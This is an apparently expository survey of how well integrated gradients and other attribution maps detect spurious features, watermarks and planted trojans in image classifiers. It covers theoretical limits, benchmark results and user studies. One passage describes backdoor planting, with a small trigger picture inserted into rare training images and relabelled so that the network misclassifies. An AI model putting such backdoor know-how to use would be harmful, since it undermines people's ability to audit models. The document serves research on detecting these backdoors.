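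In the comments, one reader doubted the whole approach because the slope at the baseline seemed irrelevant, completeness did not seem desirable, and no sensible method could provide it. Someone replied tentatively that scores hardly count as attributions unless they add up to some fixed total. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem supports the reader's point about the slope for local questions, since it works by varying the model near the baseline. It does not show that completeness is useless for dividing up a total.

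Another reader asked why one shouldn't just set features to their baseline values and observe the effect. Those who replied agreed that this takes less computation for a single connection. But finding how every connection between two layers of width d affects the network's final loss takes d² forward passes this way, while IG takes about d times the number of steps on the path. With 1,000 features and 50 steps, that is a million passes against 50,000. If only the effect on the next layer matters, d passes are enough, because switching off one feature shows its effect on every feature in that layer at once.

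The theorem applies only partly to Apollo Research's use of integrated gradients. It doesn't cover questions about the difference from a baseline, such as how much of an activation came from a given feature compared with zero. It would apply if someone took a strong connection between two features to mean that a small change in one will change the other.

Even then, the two assumptions have to hold, and the first fails for ReLU networks without biases. With a baseline of zero, IG for these networks equals the gradient times the input, as the section on input noise explained, so dividing a feature's score by its value gives the exact local slope. The construction needs a function that can bend between the baseline and the neighbourhood, and these networks can't represent one. Biases that stay fixed along the path make such bends possible, so the theorem can apply.

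In the comments, one reader thought that studying single examples might be more useful than averaging over a dataset. The reply was that, by the fifth property, the direction that matters for any single example is that of its activation vector, whatever the network computes.

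## Experiments with spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues tested how often IG misleads people about networks trained in the ordinary way, which the impossibility theorem does not establish. IG did little better than guessing in almost all of their experiments, but none of them included a spurious feature. Other researchers planted one in the training data, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, and checked whether attribution maps highlighted it. IG's maps often did, but in one study they highlighted the tag almost as strongly for some networks that ignored it.

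### Changing one feature at a time

Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks, with different random seeds, on each of eight standard datasets. Five were tables of data on wines, credit applications, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone. The other three were the image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They drew 20 test examples from each dataset and measured how each network responded to individual features or, for images, to a sample of ten pixels.

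To measure a response, they made 20 copies of the example that differed only in the feature of interest, which they moved in even steps by up to 10% of its range in either direction. They then set two tasks:

1. For recourse, the user has to say whether the output is higher on average when the feature goes up than when it goes down. The user answers "up" if the feature's attribution is above some threshold.
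2. For spurious features, the user has to say whether the output varies unusually much. It does if its variance over the copies exceeds 80% of the variances measured in the same way on 100 other examples. The user answers "yes" if the size of the attribution, ignoring its sign, is above some threshold.

They tried 40 thresholds and plotted the results as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each point on the curve shows one threshold's true positive rate on the vertical axis and its false positive rate, the share of unresponsive features wrongly flagged, on the horizontal axis. Suppose a network responds to 40 of 200 pixels. A threshold that flags 10 of those 40 and 40 of the other 160 has both rates at 25%, which puts it on the diagonal, as random guessing would. If it flagged 30 of the 40 and the same number of the others, its true positive rate would rise to 75%, and the point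 would lie far above the diagonal. A good method's curve passes close to the top left corner. Because the curve covers many thresholds, a poor result can't be due to one badly chosen threshold.

The curves for IG and SHAP stayed near the diagonal in almost every experiment. Bilodeau and colleagues computed IG with 20 steps and two baselines, one with every feature at zero (the average, for the rescaled tables) and one with every feature at its minimum. IG generally did worse with the zero baseline, but it was often close to guessing with either. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but no method did on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tables may be simple enough for the slope at an example to predict how the output changes nearby. They found similar results when they changed the features by as little as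 1% or as much as 50% of their range.

These results partly answer the objection that the theorem concerns only worst cases, because all of these networks came from ordinary training. But the image test is strange, because changing a single pixel by a tenth of its range hardly affects most image classifiers. Since the cut-off is a percentile, about a fifth of the pixels count as influential however small their effects. IG is also at a disadvantage on MNIST because, with a black baseline, it cannot rank the many black pixels, even if brightening one would change the output.

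These datasets contain no planted spurious features, and a wine's chemistry is a valid reason to assign it to a region. The experiments therefore show that IG is poor at predicting how a network responds to small changes in single features, but they do not show whether it would reveal a watermark made of hundreds of pixels.

### Planted backgrounds, watermarks and triggers

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) pasted birds onto photographs of the sky and dogs onto photographs of a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. When they tested it on the backgrounds alone, it still predicted the animal paired with the background 97% of the time.

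They then compared attribution maps for 190 images with a mask covering the whole background but not the animal. On structural similarity, where 1 means identical, IG scored 0.70, narrowly the highest of the 15 methods. The plain gradient scored 0.62 and random maps scored almost 0. A second mask weighted the background by each method's own map of the empty scene. Against this mask, IG scored 0.85 and every method scored at least 0.78. This is a weak standard because each method's own map helps define the target. VarGrad, for example, scored 0.98 on the second mask but only 0.075 on the first.

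Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, dispute that the background mask is the correct attribution. They trained a network on the same data and found that it could classify images accurately from the background alone, from the animal alone, or from both. If so, a correct map should attribute some of the prediction to the animal, and scoring it against the mask would penalise it for doing so.

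Their own design removes this ambiguity by randomising the labels. Each image keeps its label with probability r and otherwise gets the other label, so a network that uses only the original content can't expect an accuracy above max(r, 1 − r), which is chance level at r = 1/2. They then alter only the images that now have the positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a region or shifting its colours. A network that is nearly always right must be using the alteration.

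Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks in this way on pairs of similar bird species, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For those networks they measured how much of the attribution fell inside the altered region R:

share(R) = Σ |sᵢ| over pixels in R, divided by Σ |sᵢ| over all pixels

Here sᵢ is the score of pixel i. They expected a share close to 1, but none of the five methods they tested, which did not include IG, reached it consistently. SHAP did best, with 69% of its attribution in regions that covered 40% of the image on average. A map that spread its scores evenly would put 40% there.

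IG would score exactly 1 if the network ignored everything outside the region, because it assigns zero to features the function does not depend on. But a network can be highly accurate without ignoring everything outside the region. Suppose the watermark's pixels have scores that add up to 3, and 1,000 other pixels each score 0.003 or −0.003 at random. The other scores typically add up to only about 0.1 in either direction, which would rarely change a prediction. But their absolute values add up to 3, so the watermark's share is just 50%. A low share can therefore mean either that the map fails to highlight the watermark or that it highlights the watermark but also contains a lot of speckle.

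Zhou and colleagues also point out that a network can use the absence of a feature. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a network may classify an image as negative because the top is empty. A map that highlights the empty strip is then correct, but comparing it with a mask of only the watermark present would count it as wrong. They therefore include in the mask every place where an alteration could have appeared.

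In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, every training image had a planted background. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted much rarer features, called trojans. They inserted a small picture into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label, so that the network learned to classify images containing a smiley face, for instance, as "bullfrog". The four pictures changed the network's classification of 92% to 98% of new images. They then applied 16 attribution methods to images containing a trigger and correlated each map with the trigger's position. Most of the methods struggled to beat a simple edge detector. The main text reports this result for the methods as a group, so it is stronger evidence against attribution maps in general than against IG in particular.

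Casper and colleagues blurred the borders of the inserted pictures, but the objects in them, such as a star or a strawberry, still have edges. A map can therefore do fairly well on this test by outlining conspicuous objects, whether or not the network relies on them. Ruling this out requires maps of the same image from a network that ignores the feature. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) compared pairs of networks for which the relative importance of a feature was known, and found that some methods were more likely than others to overstate the importance of features that mattered less.

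### Confirming a suspicion and finding an unknown signal

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested IG with such a control in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They considered an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it uses a hospital tag on the X-ray. They measured separately whether IG could help her confirm a suspicion about the tag and whether it could help her discover the tag in the first place.

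The experiments used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, the researchers tied one class to a planted signal (a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). To check whether a network had learned the signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counted how many switched to the tied class. They called a network "spurious" if more than 85% of these images switched, and "normal" if fewer than 10% did for every signal and class.

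The table gives the structural similarities for IG, with a black baseline. The mask in the first two rows marks only the planted signal.

| Comparison | Hands, tag | Knees, tag | Dogs, tag | Hands, blur | Knees, blur | Dogs, blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious network's map and the mask | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Normal network's map and the mask | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 | – | – | – |
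| Both networks' maps, image with the signal | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Both networks' maps, image without the signal | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.35 |

Adebayo and colleagues counted a similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. By that standard, IG detected the tag when the network relied on it, at least for hands and dogs. They concluded that attribution maps can confirm a visible signal that the user already suspects.

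The second row considerably weakens this conclusion. On hand X-rays, IG matched the mask much better for the spurious network than for the normal one. On knees the gap was 0.06, and on dogs it was 0.02, about the size of the standard errors. In the dog photographs, the tag stood out in the IG map about equally whether or not the network used it. The plain gradient did worse on dogs, where its map matched the mask better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). Guided backpropagation had a wider gap than IG on knees and dogs, but also had the highest scores of the four methods for normal networks on all three datasets.

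IG may highlight unused tags partly because it multiplies gradients by pixel values, which favours bright lettering. A user who treats a highlighted tag as proof that a network relies on it would misjudge many sound networks.

None of the four methods reliably found the blurred background, even when the researchers knew where to look. For hand X-rays, a second table in the appendix gives 0.49 for IG in what seems to be the same comparison as the 0.19 above, and the paper does not explain the difference. The 0.49 is still the lowest of the four methods in that table. A black baseline suits this signal poorly because the user wants to know about the difference between a blurred background and a sharp one.

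An engineer who has never heard of the tag may have only untagged images to look at. Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that if both networks' maps look alike on those images, she will have no sign of the problem. The bottom row of the table shows only weak similarity between the IG maps. This difference does not show that a network uses a shortcut, because retraining changes IG maps even when neither network uses one. Interpreting these values would require the similarity between two normal networks, which the study does not give. The engineer also usually has only one network, so she could not make the comparison.

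Another, simpler reason why untagged images can't reveal the tag is that a network that relies on the tag must classify them in some other way, and a faithful map shows that other way. Casper and colleagues make the same point that methods that depend on a dataset can only show how a network handles features in the data. They favour methods that construct new images to trigger a given answer, and found these more useful for uncovering trojans, although there was still much room for improvement.

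All of this evidence comes from images. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar experiment on text classifiers by Bastings and colleagues (2021), who planted shortcuts and found that an attribution method's success depended on the task, the shortcut and other properties of the dataset.

### What people concluded from the maps

Both studies by Adebayo and colleagues also asked people to judge networks. In the 2020 study, 54 participants played the role of quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. More than 80% of them reported some experience with machine learning. They saw images of four dogs at a time, each with the network's prediction and an attribution map, and rated whether the network was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

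One network learned ten dog breeds from images in which each breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and a highway for pugs. These are the mean ratings for that network and for a normal one.

| Map shown | Normal network | Network trained with fixed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| IG | 2.81 | 3.05 |

A rating of 3.05 is the middle of the scale, so the participants who saw IG maps were undecided about the defective network. The comparison with the normal network is stronger evidence against IG. Participants rated the defective network 1.5 points lower than the normal one with gradient maps and 1.8 points lower with SmoothGrad, but slightly higher with IG. The researchers tested differences between the methods separately for each network, and IG's ratings differed significantly from the other two methods' ratings for both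 networks. They did not report a test of whether IG's own two ratings differed, so the slight rise may be chance. Either way, the IG maps did not visibly help participants tell the two networks apart.

Maps mattered most for this defect. Participants rejected the networks with scrambled labels, a randomised last layer or unfamiliar breeds mainly because they could see that the answers were wrong. They could not detect the network with the fixed backgrounds this way, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds as the training data.

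Oddly, IG ranked first of 15 methods against the background mask but last of three in the test with people. The results don't strictly conflict, because the two tests used different networks and images. A similarity score may register faint speckle across a background, while a person looking at the same map can't make out what it highlights, but the study did not test this explanation.

The 2022 study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Adebayo and colleagues warned one randomly chosen group that the network might use spurious signals and did not warn the other. They tested SmoothGrad but not IG. Without any explanation, participants in both groups gave the spurious network a median rating of 4. With SmoothGrad maps, the median was 3 in both groups.

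Participants rejected the network, with a median of 2, only when they had received the warning and saw results from TCAV. Knowing about the signal did not help those who had to find it in a SmoothGrad map. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images, so it can detect reliance on a hospital tag only if someone thinks to test for one.

### Watermarks on chest X-rays

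Palepu and Beam (2022) provide some of the clearest evidence in IG's favour in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*. They trained networks to detect five conditions on chest X-rays, such as an enlarged heart. They gave each condition its own symbol and stamped symbols onto 90% of the training images. The symbols matched the patient's conditions in nine out of ten stamped images and stood for conditions the patient did not have in the rest.

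They compared an ordinary convolutional network with CLIP, which learns by matching images to text, in this case radiology reports. The table shows the area under the ROC curve for the two networks trained on stamped images. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 means the network ranks every healthy patient above every sick one.

| Network | No symbols | Symbols on the sick patients | Symbols on the healthy patients |
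|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| CLIP | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |

Palepu and Beam computed IG maps with a black baseline and smoothed them with SmoothGrad. For the convolutional network trained on stamped images, the example maps highlighted almost nothing but the symbols when symbols were present. They looked very different from the maps of a network trained on clean X-rays. The maps were right that the network relied on the symbols, since moving the symbols to the wrong patients reversed its predictions almost completely. Someone who didn't know about the symbols could have noticed the problem from the maps of a few stamped images.

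The CLIP maps were misleading. They changed little when a symbol appeared, and they resembled the maps of a CLIP network trained on clean X-rays. But CLIP's area under the curve of 0.165 was far worse than guessing, so the symbols often influenced its predictions more than the disease did. Palepu and Beam took the maps' consistency as further evidence that CLIP resists shortcuts, and it did rely on the symbols less than the convolutional network did. Further training on clean X-rays raised the area to 0.648, but the researchers made the maps before that training.

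Their measure of consistency, the cosine similarity of whole maps, may be part of the problem, because a small symbol hardly affects it. If a symbol adds new scores whose squares sum to a quarter of the sum of squares for the rest of the map, the similarity between the maps with and without it is still 0.89. Those new scores could easily determine the output, because the positive and negative scores elsewhere may cancel.

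### Comparing maps from several networks

Achara and colleagues also compare maps between networks, but by region and over a whole dataset. They use their method, OSCAR, to look for shortcuts linked to a known attribute such as sex, including ones that people cannot see. OSCAR uses three networks: the one under test (T), a baseline trained on data balanced for the attribute (B), and one that predicts the attribute (S).

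For each network, OSCAR ranks the image regions by their average attribution and takes the median rank over all test images. It then measures how well the rankings of T and S agree beyond what B accounts for. If r is the correlation between two rankings, this partial correlation is

(r_TS − r_TB · r_SB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_SB²))

All three networks may favour the middle of a face, for instance, which would make T and S agree even without a shortcut. Suppose B correlates at 0.5 with T and 0.6 with S. If T and S correlate at 0.3, their partial correlation controlling for B is 0, because B accounts for all the agreement. If they correlate at 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.72.

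In one experiment, Achara and colleagues trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of faces. Only 25 of the 5,000 blond people in the training data were men, and only 25 of the 5,000 people without blond hair were women. The partial correlations were between 0.85 and 0.97. As the researchers added more blond men and dark-haired women, the correlations fell and eventually turned negative. On chest X-rays, where the shortcut was the patient's sex, the correlations fell from between 0.76 and 0.92 towards zero.

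The researchers also tested whether the regions that OSCAR identified affected the network's answers. Inside the hair classifier, they reduced the weight of regions linked to gender and increased the weight of those linked to hair. For a ResNet-50, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of hair colour and gender rose from 21% to 75%. When they shuffled the regions at random, accuracy stayed at 21% on average. This test provides better evidence than a map that looks right. On chest X-rays, however, the same method raised accuracy on the worst group from 26% to 30% for one network and lowered it from 35% to 33% for another.

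The main experiments used Grad-CAM, and those in the appendices used versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, including one designed for transformers, so none of these results are evidence about IG. OSCAR can work with any attribution method, and averaging over regions might suit IG because its scores vary so much from pixel to pixel. The user has to name the attribute in advance and have labels for it, but does not need to know where in the image the shortcut is.

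### What the different tests measure

A single IG map can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, erasing the watermark from the previous section changes the disease score, but fading it slightly does not. IG correctly highlights the watermark. In the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, this would count as a false positive because they made only small changes. In a test with a planted feature, it would count as a success because the mask covers the watermark. A participant in a user study would reject the network only if they could see the watermark in the map and knew that it should not matter.

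The tests also depend on different assumptions. Changing a pixel and rerunning the network correctly shows how that network responds, without assumptions about what it learned, but only for changes of the size and kind tested. A planted feature can be as large as a real watermark, but its mask is a fair standard only if the network relies on the feature and little else. Without a normal network for comparison, such a test also gives high scores to maps that highlight anything conspicuous. Having people rate the maps comes closest to how a hospital or company would use them, but the ratings depend on the display, the participants' knowledge and the answers shown beside the maps, as well as on the attribution method.
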